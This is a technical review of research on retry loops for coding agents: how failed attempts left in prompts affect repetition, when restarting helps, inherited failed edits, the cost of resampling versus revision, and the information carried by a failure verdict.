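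The record contains both the failed call and an error message. To separate their effects, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral reply, "Call recorded." The text of the call alone accounted for 83% of the increase in repetition. The error message made repetition slightly more likely still, perhaps because it named the tool and the argument again. In a second set of experiments, Gumaan gave three of the models broken Python programs with the interpreter's real error output. There the error message made the models less likely to repeat the failed program, but the tendency to copy it had a far larger effect in the opposite direction.

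Adding the tool's signature and a hint about the right argument to the error message therefore left the model about as likely to repeat the failed call as before, and so did an instruction not to repeat failed calls. Replacing the call with a description of the failure, such as "an argument name was not recognised", removed 76% of the effect.

Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work freely on 24 tasks at temperature zero, with up to six steps per task.

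| What follows a failure | Tasks solved | Failed calls that exactly repeat an earlier one |
|---|---|---|
| The call and its error message stay | 42% | 31% |
| The same, plus an instruction not to repeat | 58% | 24% |
| A description replaces the call | 33% | 16% |
| The loop deletes the failed step | 33% | 80% |
| The call stays, but software blocks exact repeats | 42% | 8% |
| A description, and software blocks exact repeats | 33% | 7% |

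Deleting the failed step led to the most repetition because it restored the original prompt, which produces the same call again at temperature zero. Resampling at a higher temperature avoids this. Blocking exact repeats nearly eliminated them but didn't increase the number of tasks solved. In one run, after a block, the model wrote the same call again with pieces of the error message added as an extra argument. The instruction not to repeat coincided with the most solved tasks, 14 compared with 10, even though it had no clear effect on repetition. Gumaan doesn't explain this result.

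These models are very small (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters), so the numbers may not carry over to the models that now do most programming work. Within each model family, the larger model showed the weaker effect. A line through the six results reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that point to anywhere between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan advises against relying on it.

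Much larger models can still keep their wrong answers, at least on picture puzzles. In *AhaPro* (2026), the experimenters removed a model's earlier reasoning but kept the evidence that conflicted with its answer. The rate at which Qwen 3.7 Plus kept its wrong answer then fell by 31.7 percentage points, and the rate for Qwen 3.8 Max fell by 38.6 points. However, both models found the right answer only slightly more often, and they made more errors on puzzles they had already got right. In the notation above, s fell a great deal but r stayed low.

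### Does a failed attempt contaminate the next one?

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, puts the cost of keeping a failed attempt much higher. The argument rests on what Yang calls the Context-Contaminated Restart Model, in which an attempt has T steps and passes only if every step succeeds. Each step fails with probability ε₀ in the first attempt and with a higher probability ε₁ in all later ones, because the prompt now contains a failure. The first attempt passes with probability p₀ = (1 − ε₀)^T and each later one with probability p₁ = (1 − ε₁)^T, so the chance of a pass within K attempts is

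```
1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K−1)
```

Yang applies this to the coding agent Verdent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues. Verdent resolved 76.1% in one attempt and 81.2% within three. Yang calculates that three independent attempts would have resolved 98.6% and attributes the 17.4-point gap to contamination.

The calculation doesn't support that conclusion. The 98.6% figure is 1 − (1 − 0.761)³, which assumes every issue has the same 76.1% chance of being solved on each try. As the previous section showed, using the average pass rate overstates pass@k whenever tasks differ in difficulty. An agent that always solves 71.8% of the issues, never solves 13.9%, and has a 30% chance per try of solving each of the remaining 14.3% would resolve 76.1% in one try and 81.2% within three, exactly as observed, even if every attempt started fresh with only the issue in the prompt.

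The same example shows why later attempts look so much worse than first ones. In Yang's formula, p₁ has to be only 11.3%, compared with 76.1% for the first attempt. In the example, an issue that has failed once has a 12.6% chance of passing on the next fresh try, simply because most of the easy issues have already passed.

Yang's other data support the same conclusion. For two agents that retried from a fresh start, the single-rate calculation predicts 86.7% and 79.0% after five attempts, but the actual figures were 49.5% and 44.1%. These gaps are about twice as large as Verdent's, even though no prompt contained a failed attempt. Yang attributes them to differences in task difficulty, which could equally well explain all of Verdent's gap. It is also unclear whether Verdent's attempts shared a prompt. Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* defines its measure as the share of issues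 resolved "within up to three attempts", which could also describe fresh attempts.

The paper reports that the model fits the data with an error below 0.001, but Yang solved the formula for the p₁ that gives 81.2%, so a close fit was guaranteed. The theorem that a clean restart always beats a contaminated one follows directly from the assumption that ε₁ is larger than ε₀.

A better test retries the same failures with and without a record of what went wrong. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, did this with 75 real Python bugs and GPT-5.4 mini. They collected 181 failed attempts and retried each one five times, always from the original files. The model fixed 54 (29.8%) with the original prompt alone and 71 when the prompt also included a shortened transcript of the failed attempt. It fixed 67 with a lesson it had written from that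 transcript, 64 with an automatic digest of the test results, and 72 with both the lesson and the digest.

None of these gains is statistically significant after correcting for testing several kinds of retry, but the confidence intervals rule out a loss of more than about two points. That makes contamination on anything near the scale Yang proposes unlikely. The benefit also didn't come merely from learning that an earlier attempt had failed. In a follow-up, a notice of the failure alone made no significant difference, and the transcript fixed 12.2 points more of the failures than the notice did.

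Two other findings by Ye and colleagues make the gains look smaller. Retries with the earlier test results in the prompt more often broke other tests in the project. The difficulty of the bug also mattered far more than the contents of the prompt. Of the 181 failures, 63 were not fixed by any of the five kinds of retry, and 17 were fixed by all five.

### When to abandon an attempt

Yang advises clearing the context before every retry. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, tried a version of this on four hard issues from SWE-bench Verified. Their agent, running GPT-5.6 Luna, often got stuck producing replies in an invalid format. In the treated runs, the software reset the agent after three invalid replies in a row. It discarded the conversation, kept the edited files, and gave a fresh copy of the model the original issue and a short summary of which files had changed.

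Format errors ended 90% of the runs without the reset and none of the runs with it. But the runs with the reset continued to their limit of 60 calls, solved 0 of 20 attempts compared with 1 of 20 without it, and cost 56.7% more. This suggests that stale conversation wasn't the only thing preventing the agent from finding a solution, though a test on only four very hard tasks can't show that fresh context is useless. The reset also kept the edited files, so wrong edits may have hindered the agent in the new conversation.

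A full restart, with the original files restored, is a gamble on the new attempt doing better than the old one would have. Jain and Vedam work out the odds. Let q be the chance that the current attempt would succeed if left alone, and p the chance that a new one succeeds with the remaining budget. Suppose a monitor stops a share τ of the attempts that would fail and a share φ of those that would succeed. Restarting whatever it stops changes the success rate by

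```
(1 − q)τp − qφ(1 − p)
```

With q = 0.5, τ = 0.9 and φ = 0.1, the monitor is right 90% of the time. Using it lowers the success rate by five percentage points if p is zero and raises it by 35 if p is 0.8. Predicting failure accurately helps little on tasks where a new attempt would also fail.

The right moment to restart also differs between models. On seven issues, restarting GPT-5.6 Luna after 16 of its 30 calls raised its success rate from 82.9% to 85.1%, but the whole gain came from one unfinished attempt on one issue. The same rule cut DeepSeek V4 Flash's success rate from 68.6% to 26.3%, because many of its successful attempts needed more than 16 calls.

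Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, got better results by carrying over the interrupted attempt's edits. They trained a small monitor to predict failure from the issue and the agent's most recent eight steps. When it raised an alarm, a new attempt began with an empty conversation, the original files and a patch containing those edits. The patch was not applied by default, and the prompt described it as an unverified lead that the agent could inspect, apply or ignore.

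On SWE-bench Verified, with the monitor set to interrupt about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded, restarting with the patch available raised Qwen3.6-27B's score from 66.6% to 71.8%. Restarting without it raised the score to only 66.8%. According to the published rates, the monitor stopped about 23% of all runs correctly, because they would have failed, and 16% wrongly, because they would have succeeded. Restarts without the patch solved a fifth of the first group but failed on over a quarter of the second, so a gain of 4.6 points and a loss of 4.4 nearly cancelled out. Restarts with the patch solved 29% of the first group and failed on 9% of the second.

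The patch mostly protected good work from false alarms, but it also helped with genuine failures. Restarts with the patch raised total token use by 43.8%, compared with 18.2% for restarts without it. For Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-31B, the patch's advantage over a plain restart was smaller, between 1.2 and 2.2 points. Wang and colleagues also considered putting a written summary of the old attempt into the new prompt. They rejected this because they saw long summaries tie the new attempt to the old one's faulty reasoning, though they give no figures for this effect.

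### When the failed work stays in the files

A coding agent can inherit a failed attempt even with an empty conversation, because the edits are still on the disk. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this hurts the next attempt. They collected 198 states in which one agent had declared a task finished although hidden tests still failed. A second agent then received the original request and the files as the first agent had left them, with no sign that the earlier attempt had failed. Most of the inherited work was nearly right. On tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming jobs, the median state passed 98.4% of the hidden tests.

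All five agents did much worse than when they started the same tasks from scratch. On DeepSWE, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 72.2% to 20.0% and GPT-6 Sol from 65.6% to 33.5%, and the drops across the five agents ranged from 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points. In most failed runs, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the beginning, even though the same agents passed 73% to 88% of those tests when they started from scratch.

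Li and colleagues call this acceptance bias: the agents treated the existing work as a guide to what remained to be done, instead of checking it against the request. In every run on DeepSWE, the agents looked at the inherited changes, and they never discarded them entirely. On one task, Gemini 3.8 Flash read the changes, ran the project's own tests, which passed, and submitted after 43 steps without editing any files. It had passed all 11 of the failing hidden tests when it started from scratch.

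In a retry loop, the validator would have rejected that work, and the next prompt could have included the rejection. *SWE-Residual* therefore measures the harm from failed work that nobody has labelled as failed. Wang and colleagues' agents also had access to a failed attempt's edits, but they knew the edits were unverified and had to choose to apply them. That difference probably explains much of the contrast in results, although nobody has tested both arrangements on the same tasks and models.

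Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested the value of an honest label directly. Their agents filled in plans, such as a week of meals, by looking up values and entering them one at a time. The experimenters froze 319 runs two-thirds of the way through the task, after the agent had made a wrong entry, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue them. With a note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value, the models got 66% of the next few entries right, against 51% with an uninformative note of the same length. In another condition, the experimenters rewrote the history so that the agent appeared to have entered the correct value, while the plan itself still held the wrong one. This lowered the score from 50% to 44%, even though the prompt contained the correct value.

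### What to keep after a failure

For a coding loop that restores the original files before each retry, keeping the failed attempt and its test output in the prompt is a reasonable default with a capable model. Ye and colleagues' results lean towards keeping them, and a written lesson needs an extra model call and did no better than the transcript. With a model of one or two billion parameters, a short description of the failure is safer than the failed text, at least for avoiding repetition. If the model has started to repeat itself, it is sensible to leave out both the failed text and the description, provided the temperature is above zero.

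If the loop doesn't restore the files, deleting the conversation is a mistake, because the next attempt starts with the failed edits but no evidence that they failed. In that case, the prompt should state that the existing work failed its tests and ideally let the model choose whether to build on it.

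## For the same cost, does resampling or revising solve more tasks?

Including a failed attempt in the next prompt can raise the chance of a pass but still waste money, because longer prompts cost more to process. In the experiment by Ye and colleagues, including a transcript of the failed attempt raised the number of fixes by 31%, so it lowered the cost per fix only if it made each retry less than 31% more expensive.

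### What to hold equal

A fair comparison gives both methods the same budget, but researchers measure budgets in different ways. Some count attempts, so each complete program counts equally, however long its prompt was. Others count output tokens, including any explanation the model writes, or total tokens, which also include the prompt. If the budget is in money, prompt tokens count for less than output tokens because providers usually charge less for them. Measuring elapsed time favours resampling because fresh attempts can run in parallel.

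Which method solves more tasks on the same budget can depend on how you measure the budget. As an invented example, suppose a task description takes 600 tokens and a program takes 400, so a fresh attempt uses 1,000 tokens. To revise, the model reads the task, the failed program and 800 tokens of test output, then writes a new 400-token program, which uses 2,200 tokens. The revision and the fresh attempt are equal if you count attempts or output tokens, but the revision uses 2.2 times as many total tokens. If reading a token costs a fifth as much as writing one, the revision costs about 1.5 times as much as the fresh attempt.

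### The break-even rule

If a fresh attempt passes with probability 0.2, a loop needs five of them on average, or 5,000 tokens, to get a pass. Now suppose that after a failure the loop makes one revision, which passes with probability r, and goes back to fresh attempts if the revision fails. The average cost from that point is 2,200 + (1 − r) × 5,000 tokens. This is less than 5,000 only if r is above 2,200/5,000, or 0.44. In general, with p as the chance that a fresh attempt passes, a revision is worth its cost if

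```
r > p × (cost of a revision / cost of a fresh attempt)
```

In this example, a revision beats a fresh attempt on monetary cost if it passes more than 29% of the time, and on attempts or output tokens if it passes more than 20% of the time. A revision that passes 35% of the time therefore wins on those three measures but loses on total tokens.

The threshold drops from 0.44 to 0.39 if the budget is fixed and leftover tokens have no value. One revision uses as much of the budget as 2.2 fresh attempts, and the chance of at least one pass among those is 1 − 0.8^2.2, or 39%.

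The rule assumes that both probabilities stay constant, which they rarely do. In the earlier example, half the tasks have a pass probability of 0.5 and half have 0.01. A fresh attempt passes 17.4% of the time on tasks that have already failed once, compared with 25.5% over all tasks. With the costs above, a revision then needs to pass 38% of the time, rather than the 56% implied by the average pass rate. Revisions also usually pass less often as the easy failures get fixed. To use the rule, you need to know how often each method passes on tasks that have already failed.

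### Self-repair in older models

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared resampling with revision using Code Llama 13B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now old. The tasks came from HumanEval and a 300-task sample of APPS, a harder collection. For revision, the model first wrote several programs. For each one that failed, it read the error message, explained the mistake and wrote a repaired program. For resampling, it wrote the same total number of programs, all from scratch.

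Repair's gains over resampling were modest and depended on the split between first programs and repairs. With GPT-4 on APPS, ten first programs with one repair each had 1.05 times the pass rate of 20 fresh programs, while two first programs with ten repairs each had 0.97 times the pass rate of 22 fresh ones. Repair works best on a program that is already nearly right, and a set of ten is more likely to include one than a set of two. With the best split, repair beat resampling by 8% for GPT-4 on APPS and by 10% for Code Llama on HumanEval. GPT-3.5 gained little on either benchmark overall, but up to 34% on the hardest APPS problems.

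It was hard to predict when repair would solve more tasks than resampling, because repairs and fresh attempts both tend to pass more often on easier problems. GPT-4's repairs passed 28.8% of the time on introductory APPS problems and 8.6% of the time on competition problems.

In an appendix, Olausson and colleagues repeated the comparison with equal numbers of generated tokens, including those in the explanations. The trends were similar, though repair looked somewhat less useful when the attempts ran one at a time. Neither version counts prompt tokens, so both probably overstate the benefit of repair.

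Better explanations of the mistakes made repair much more effective. When GPT-4 explained GPT-3.5's mistakes on APPS, the share of GPT-3.5's repairs that passed rose from 4.7% to 11.5%, and repair beat fresh sampling at every budget. In a smaller study, 16 people, nearly all graduate students, explained the faults in 40 failing GPT-4 programs. GPT-4's repairs passed 52.6% of the time with the human explanations and 33.3% of the time with its own. Olausson and colleagues judged 32 of 80 GPT-4 explanations obviously wrong, compared with 7 of 80 human ones.

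A single explanation could determine whether repairs passed. For one failing program, all 25 repairs based on one of GPT-4's explanations failed, while all 25 based on another passed. The same was true of the two human explanations of that program.

However, the gains from better explanations weren't measured at equal cost. Olausson and colleagues didn't record how long people spent debugging, and they counted a GPT-4 token the same as a token from a cheaper model.

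### Revision on contest problems

*What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?* (Zheng, Decugis and colleagues, 2024) compares revision with fresh sampling on CodeContests, a set of programming-contest problems. With either method, the model could generate three programs and submit one, which was scored on hidden tests. In the revision runs, the model saw the public test results after each failure. Some runs also used reasoning prompts, which ask the model to work on the problem before writing code, for instance by describing a solution in words.

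| Model | Fresh programs | Fresh, with reasoning prompts | Revision | Revision, with reasoning prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.6% | 29.0% | 23.1% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.3% | 28.9% | 29.5% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 32.9% | 31.8% | 35.4% | 40.1% |

Revision alone helped the Llama models slightly but lowered GPT-4o's score by 4.5 points. With reasoning prompts, revision did better for all three models, but the budget of three programs doesn't count the extra tokens that reasoning takes. The advantage also nearly disappeared with a larger budget. With 30 programs and ten submissions, at a higher temperature, Llama 3.1 70B solved 47.8% of the problems using fresh programs and reasoning prompts, and 48.4% when revision was added.

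Zheng and colleagues also show that measuring compute by the number of revision chains, instead of the number of programs, can make long chains look good. With ten chains per problem, Llama 3.1 70B solved more problems the longer each chain was, but longer chains contain more programs. When the total was fixed at 100 programs, chains of more than three programs did worse than shorter ones.

More detailed feedback often didn't help, and for most models a bare verdict or a list of failed tests worked best. Detailed feedback made each program more similar to the one before. Zheng and colleagues suggest that staying close to the previous program is useful for fixing simple bugs, but that hard contest problems require a different idea.

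### Three possible reasons why fresh attempts win

In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) investigated why revision does worse than resampling. They used reasoning models (models that write a long chain of thought before answering), including Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 and two smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They compared sequences of up to eight solutions with the same number of independent ones. In some sequences the model saw all its earlier solutions, and in others only the latest.

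The problems came from the 2025 AIME and from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent programming-contest problems. On the AIME, the final answer was chosen by majority vote among the independent answers. On LiveCodeBench, it was the program that passed the most tests, counting both the public tests and extra ones written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Independent sampling did better on both benchmarks.

We can't infer much about loops with a validator from the AIME result, because its chains had no validator. The software only prompted the model to answer again or to look for problems in its previous answer. On LiveCodeBench, some chains received the errors from the public tests.

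Gu and colleagues first considered the selection step, because independent sampling ends by choosing among several solutions, whereas a chain normally returns its last one. Giving the chains the same step narrowed the gap on LiveCodeBench, because some chains had replaced a correct program with a wrong one and selection could recover the correct one. But the gap remained, and it grew when they used the hidden tests to select solutions.

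Another possible explanation for the gap is prompt length. To test this, Gu and colleagues put up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code in front of each LiveCodeBench problem and drew independent solutions. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 62.2% of the problems per attempt with no extra text and 63.2% with 32,000 tokens. The best of eight attempts solved 77.8% in both cases, so length alone doesn't explain the gap.

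The remaining explanation was a lack of exploration. When the models could see an earlier solution, they wrote less reasoning and changed little. In one chain, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the same program three times while the same public test kept failing. Gu and colleagues also measured how similar Gemini 2.5 Flash's programs were to each other. On one of their two measures, where 1 is the maximum, independent programs averaged 0.88 and programs from the same chain averaged 0.96.

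Similarity scores can't establish what causes the gap, but another of their experiments comes closer. They put a chain's earlier solutions in the prompt and drew several independent solutions from it. One draw from this longer prompt did better than one from the original, but with several draws the original did better, because additional draws from the longer prompt added little. Revision can therefore improve the next attempt and still do worse than resampling over the whole compute budget.

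When the chains also received errors from the hidden tests, they caught up with independent sampling for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the 14-billion-parameter distilled model, but not for the 7-billion one. With only public tests, a chain had to stop once its program passed them, even if the program was wrong. Gu and colleagues treat the fuller feedback as unrealistic because users rarely have access to hidden tests. But many retry loops show the model errors from every test they use to accept a program, so this result is the most relevant one for those loops.

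The chains also wrote less reasoning per solution, so independent sampling's lead at equal numbers of solutions would probably shrink if both methods used the same number of output tokens.

### Repairing short programs

The case for revision looks stronger in *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026), which tested seven models with up to four repairs after the first attempt. Repairs raised the pass rate by 4.9 to 17.1 points on HumanEval and by 16.0 to 30.0 points on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. The first two repairs produced 76% to 95% of the gain.

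These gains are relative to a single attempt, not to resampling at the same cost. Some also have little to do with debugging. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most on HumanEval partly because its written reasoning sometimes kept the software from extracting its code on the first attempt.

Repair worked best when the error message pointed almost directly to the fix. On HumanEval, the models eventually repaired about 77% of name errors, in which a program uses a name it never defined. They repaired about 66% of syntax errors and only 45% of assertion errors, in which the program runs but returns the wrong result. The message for a name error includes the undefined name, but after an assertion error the model has to work out what is wrong with the program's logic.

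Arimbur then compared repair with five independent samples for four of the models and concluded that repair always uses fewer tokens. This is probably because the stopping rules differed. Repair stopped once an attempt passed, but the resampling totals appear to include all five samples for every problem, even when the first one passed. The last column of the table gives an estimate of the most tokens resampling would have used if it had also stopped once a sample passed, assuming the first sample passed as often as the first attempt did in the repair runs.

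| Model | Solved by repair | Solved by resampling | Tokens for repair | Tokens for resampling | Resampling, stopping at a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% | 195,000 | 219,000 | 101,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% | 112,000 | 231,000 | 78,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% | 155,000 | 255,000 | 101,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% | 102,000 | 223,000 | 66,000 |

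Sampling Llama 3.3 70B five times on each of 164 problems produces 820 samples, at about 280 tokens each. In the repair run, 28 problems failed at first. Drawing one sample for every problem and four more for each of those 28 would take 276 samples, or about 78,000 tokens. By the same arithmetic, an average repair uses about 900 tokens, a little over three times as many as a fresh sample, because the prompt also contains the failed program and the error.

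Under the break-even rule, the two methods look about equal for this model. Its first repair attempts fixed 11 of the 28 failures, or 39%. A fresh sample costs a third as much as a repair, so it has to fix about 12% of them to break even. If all 28 problems were equally hard, resampling's final score implies a rate of about 14% per sample.

Repair's lead in problems solved is also uncertain. Llama 3.3 70B solved four more problems (2.4 points) with repair than with resampling, but two runs of the same model with the same repair prompt, both at temperature zero, differed by 3.1 points after two repairs (90.9% and 87.8%). The methods also used different temperatures, zero for repair and 0.8 for resampling. The comparison still gives fairly good evidence that repair can compete with resampling when both get the same number of attempts, at least for models larger than the 8-billion-parameter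 one.

### When a revision is cheaper than starting again

On long tasks, a revision can cost less than a fresh attempt. In *CodeHOI*, Park, Chang and Park (2026) had agents write programs that simulate hands manipulating objects, for example lifting the lid off a pot. A deterministic checker measured violations of physical laws, and a model reviewed rendered images and described what to fix. The final result counted as solving the task if it met hidden conditions.

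With up to three revisions, success rates on 80 tasks rose from 60.0% to 73.8% for GPT-6 Astra and from 47.5% to 61.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each gained 6.3 points. Because each revision also gives the model another try, Park and colleagues ran a control with Opus 5.5 on the 40 tasks where its first result failed and the evaluator rejected it. Each new round started from the original task, with no code or reviews from earlier rounds.

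| Extra rounds | Solved with feedback | Solved by fresh attempts | Mean cost with feedback | Mean cost of fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% | $8.02 | $9.76 |
| 2 | 22.5% | 15.0% | $10.00 | $13.48 |
| 3 | 27.5% | 22.5% | $11.45 | $16.95 |

Both cost columns include $5.63 for the first round. After three extra rounds, feedback had solved 11 tasks and fresh attempts had solved 9. The difference is 5.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −12.1 to 22.1, so either method could be better at solving these tasks.

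The difference in cost is more convincing. The first revision cost $2.39 on average and the first fresh attempt $4.13, so a revision could pass 42% less often and still cost the same per solved task. Later rounds exaggerate the saving a little, because the revision loop could stop when it made no progress and the fresh-attempt control could not. Even so, revision with feedback solved nine tasks after two rounds for $10.00, while fresh attempts needed three rounds and $16.95 to solve as many.

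Feedback also made the evaluator's approval more reliable. Nine of the 12 revised results the evaluator accepted solved the task, compared with three of the seven it accepted in the control.

### When repair can't fix the fault

Sometimes a failure calls for a different design. *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026) used models to design numerical methods that solve differential equations while preserving properties such as conservation. The model chose each method's structure, a deterministic program calculated its coefficients, and a verifier tested the result.

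After some failures, chosen at random, the system gave the model a diagnosis and a chance to refine the failed proposal. The verifier accepted 20 of 42 refined proposals (48%) and 25 of 55 fresh ones (45%), which is not a meaningful difference. Refining probably had no clear advantage because almost every impossible design had the same kind of fault, which changing one part was unlikely to fix. In 637 of the 638 cases where the system could identify the conflicting constraints, the design failed a set of equations that link the whole method together.

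Information about earlier proposals still helped. When the prompt included an archive of past designs and their full measurements, 55.0% of proposals passed, compared with 16.7% without an archive. The archive made prompts longer, but it raised the number of accepted designs per million tokens from 37.9 to 85.1.

De Curtò and de Zarzà generated the schedules of models and roles separately for each condition, so differences between the schedules may have affected the archive comparison. The archive also mixes resampling with revision, since a "fresh" proposal could still draw on earlier results. But the comparison suggests that a model can learn more from seeing many designs and their results than from repairing the last one.

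### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how much a revision costs compared with a fresh attempt. For Arimbur's short functions, a repair used about three times as many tokens as a fresh sample, because reading the failed program and its error took more tokens than writing a new function. In *CodeHOI*, a revision cost 42% less than a fresh attempt, which meant building the whole scene again. A developer can measure this ratio from a few logged runs before deciding which method to use.

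Model strength also matters, though mostly relative to the task. Resampling worked better than revision for the weakest model in Arimbur's comparison, the very small code models in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, and the 7-billion-parameter model in the study by Gu and colleagues. A weak model is more likely to misdiagnose its mistake or copy it. Yet plain revision hurt GPT-4o on contest problems and helped Code Llama, a much weaker model, on HumanEval.

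Revision helps only if the feedback contains something the model can use. Human explanations helped GPT-4 a lot, and a name error is easier to repair than a failed assertion. But more detail isn't always better. On contest problems, it mainly led models to make small edits.

Difficulty doesn't consistently favor either method, because a hard task lowers the chance of success for both. How the attempt failed matters more. Revision keeps the good work when a program has the right approach and a local bug, but when the approach is wrong, showing the program to the model tends to keep the next attempt close to it. This would explain why GPT-3.5 gained most from repair on hard APPS problems, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with independent samples on the hardest LiveCodeBench problems. Nobody running a loop knows in advance which kind of failure they have, which is a good reason to mix the two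 methods.

### Choosing at each step

A simple way to combine resampling and revision is to draw several fresh programs and repair each one once. In experiments by Olausson and colleagues, this was usually the best way to split the compute. A more flexible approach is to choose, after every failure, which program to work on next.

REx, a method from 2024, treats choosing which program to refine next as a bandit problem, like a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown odds. According to *Progressive Content Refinement with Decaying Reward Joint LinUCB* (2026), each program is a machine and each refinement is a pull, with a reward if the result passes the tests. REx chooses by Thompson sampling. It keeps a probability distribution over each program's chance of success, draws one random value from each distribution, and refines the program with the highest value. This way, it refines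 promising programs most often but still tries the others occasionally.

A simple version of Thompson sampling could use a beta distribution with parameters 1 + Ch and 1 + C(1 − h) + N, where h is the share of tests the program passes, N is the number of failed refinements so far, and C sets the weight of the test results. With C = 20, a program that passes 80% of its tests starts with a 77% expected chance of a successful refinement, and one that passes half of them starts with 50%. After 12 failed refinements, the first program's expected chance has fallen to 50%. The original prompt can be one more option, so the same rule decides when to start again. *TGPR* (2025) also uses Thompson sampling to choose programs to refine, but only during training, and the trained model works without the search.

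Two programs that pass the same share of tests can be very different distances from a correct one, so that share is a crude guide to progress. In *Make Every Expansion Count*, Sharony, Greenberg and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, CodeTriage (0.6 billion parameters), to choose among proposed repairs. Before a larger model writes the revised program, CodeTriage reads the test output, a diagnosis of the failure and a short description of a proposed edit, then predicts how many steps it would take to reach a fix through that edit.

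CodeTriage ranks the edits by averaging the predicted chances of a fix within one step, two steps, and so on up to the limit. If the limit is three steps, an edit with a 30% chance of working at once, and no chance later, scores (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3)/3 = 0.3. An edit with chances of 10%, 30% and 50% within one, two and three steps also scores 0.3. The second edit is more likely to lead to a fix within three steps, but it would probably take longer.

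Sharony and colleagues compared search methods on 5,001 trees of repairs that Qwen3-Coder-30B had generated in advance. Every tree contained a fix. CodeTriage needed 11.5 program revisions on average to find one, while random choice needed 16.5. The earlier method that needed the fewest, a tree search called AB-MCTS, took 14.6. CodeTriage also used 12% fewer output tokens than REx. It needed 22% more revisions without the text of the proposed edits, and 16% more without the test output and diagnosis.

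CodeTriage's advantage was much smaller with 11 other models that it had not seen in training. With a limit of 16 revisions, CodeTriage solved 84.8% of the problems and REx solved 83.8%. The order of the search mattered less because these tests included programs that no search could fix and many that needed only a few revisions.

Every search in this study started from an existing program and was limited to repairs descended from it. The results therefore show that reading a failure helps in choosing between revisions, but they don't test whether it also helps in deciding when to abandon them all and sample a new program.

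## What can a model learn from being told only that it failed?

CodeTriage made better choices when it could read the test output and a diagnosis. Many models get only a verdict, such as "wrong answer" from a contest website or a user's report that the result doesn't work. How much the verdict helps depends on how much information it contains and what the model can work out for itself.

### The information in a verdict

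An event with probability P carries log₂(1/P) bits of information, so the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit. If an attempt has a 20% chance of passing, a failure has probability 0.8 and carries only 0.32 bits. A pass carries 2.32 bits, but the loop stops after a pass, so no later attempt can use that information.

A failure carries less information on harder tasks, where the model most needs help. If each attempt has a 1% chance of passing, a failure carries 0.014 bits, and 50 failures in a row carry less than one bit in total. A failing verdict also doesn't locate the error. A program with one wrong character gets the same verdict as one that solves a different problem.

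A guessing game shows how much a model loses by being told only that it failed. Suppose you have to find a hidden code of ten binary digits, and all 1,024 codes are equally likely.

| Feedback after a wrong guess | Tries needed |
|---|---|
| Verdict only, guessing at random | 1,024 on average |
| Verdict only, never repeating a guess | about 512 on average |
| Position of the first wrong digit | at most 11 |
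| Positions of all the wrong digits | at most 2 |

Guessing a ten-digit binary code at random until one is accepted is resampling. Remembering the failed guesses only halves the average number of tries, because each failure rules out just one code. If you also learn the position of the first wrong digit, you can flip that digit and keep the rest, so you will fail at most ten times. A random first guess has five wrong digits on average, so you would typically need about six tries.

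A random 10-digit binary code contains 10 bits of information. If a model guesses the code and learns only that its first guess was wrong, it gains 0.0014 bits. If it also learns the position of the first wrong digit, it gains about 2 bits on average, and if it learns the positions of all the wrong digits, it gains all 10.

If you know that a binary digit is wrong, you also know its correct value, but a wrong decimal digit leaves up to nine alternatives. Guessing a ten-digit decimal code could therefore take 91 tries, even if you were told the position of the first wrong digit after each try. If you were also told the correct value for that position, you would need at most 11. If you were told only whether the whole code was right, you would need about five billion tries on average, even without repeating a guess.

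Programs are easier than codes because many wrong programs share the same mistake. In the same invented numbers as before, 60% of the model's attempts at the median task omit the even case, 20% return the mean of the whole list, and 20% are correct. Suppose an attempt fails because it omits the even case. If the model rereads the program and identifies the mistake, it can avoid every program with that mistake, and its chance of passing rises from 20% to 50%. If it avoids only that exact program, its chance hardly changes. The verdict is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the model's ability to identify the mistake and avoid it.

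### When counterexamples help

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) compares learners that receive only a verdict with learners that also receive a counterexample. The learner proposes a rule, and a teacher answers yes if it matches the hidden rule. Otherwise, the teacher answers no and may add a counterexample, which is a case on which the two rules disagree. The setup closely resembles a retry loop, except that this teacher never accepts a wrong rule.

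Counterexamples can save an exponential number of guesses. Suppose there are n true/false variables and the hidden rule is a list of requirements, each about one variable, such as "x₁ is true and x₃ is false". The learner first proposes every possible requirement at once, which no case can satisfy, so the teacher has to answer with a case that the hidden rule accepts. The learner deletes every requirement that this case violates and proposes the rest.

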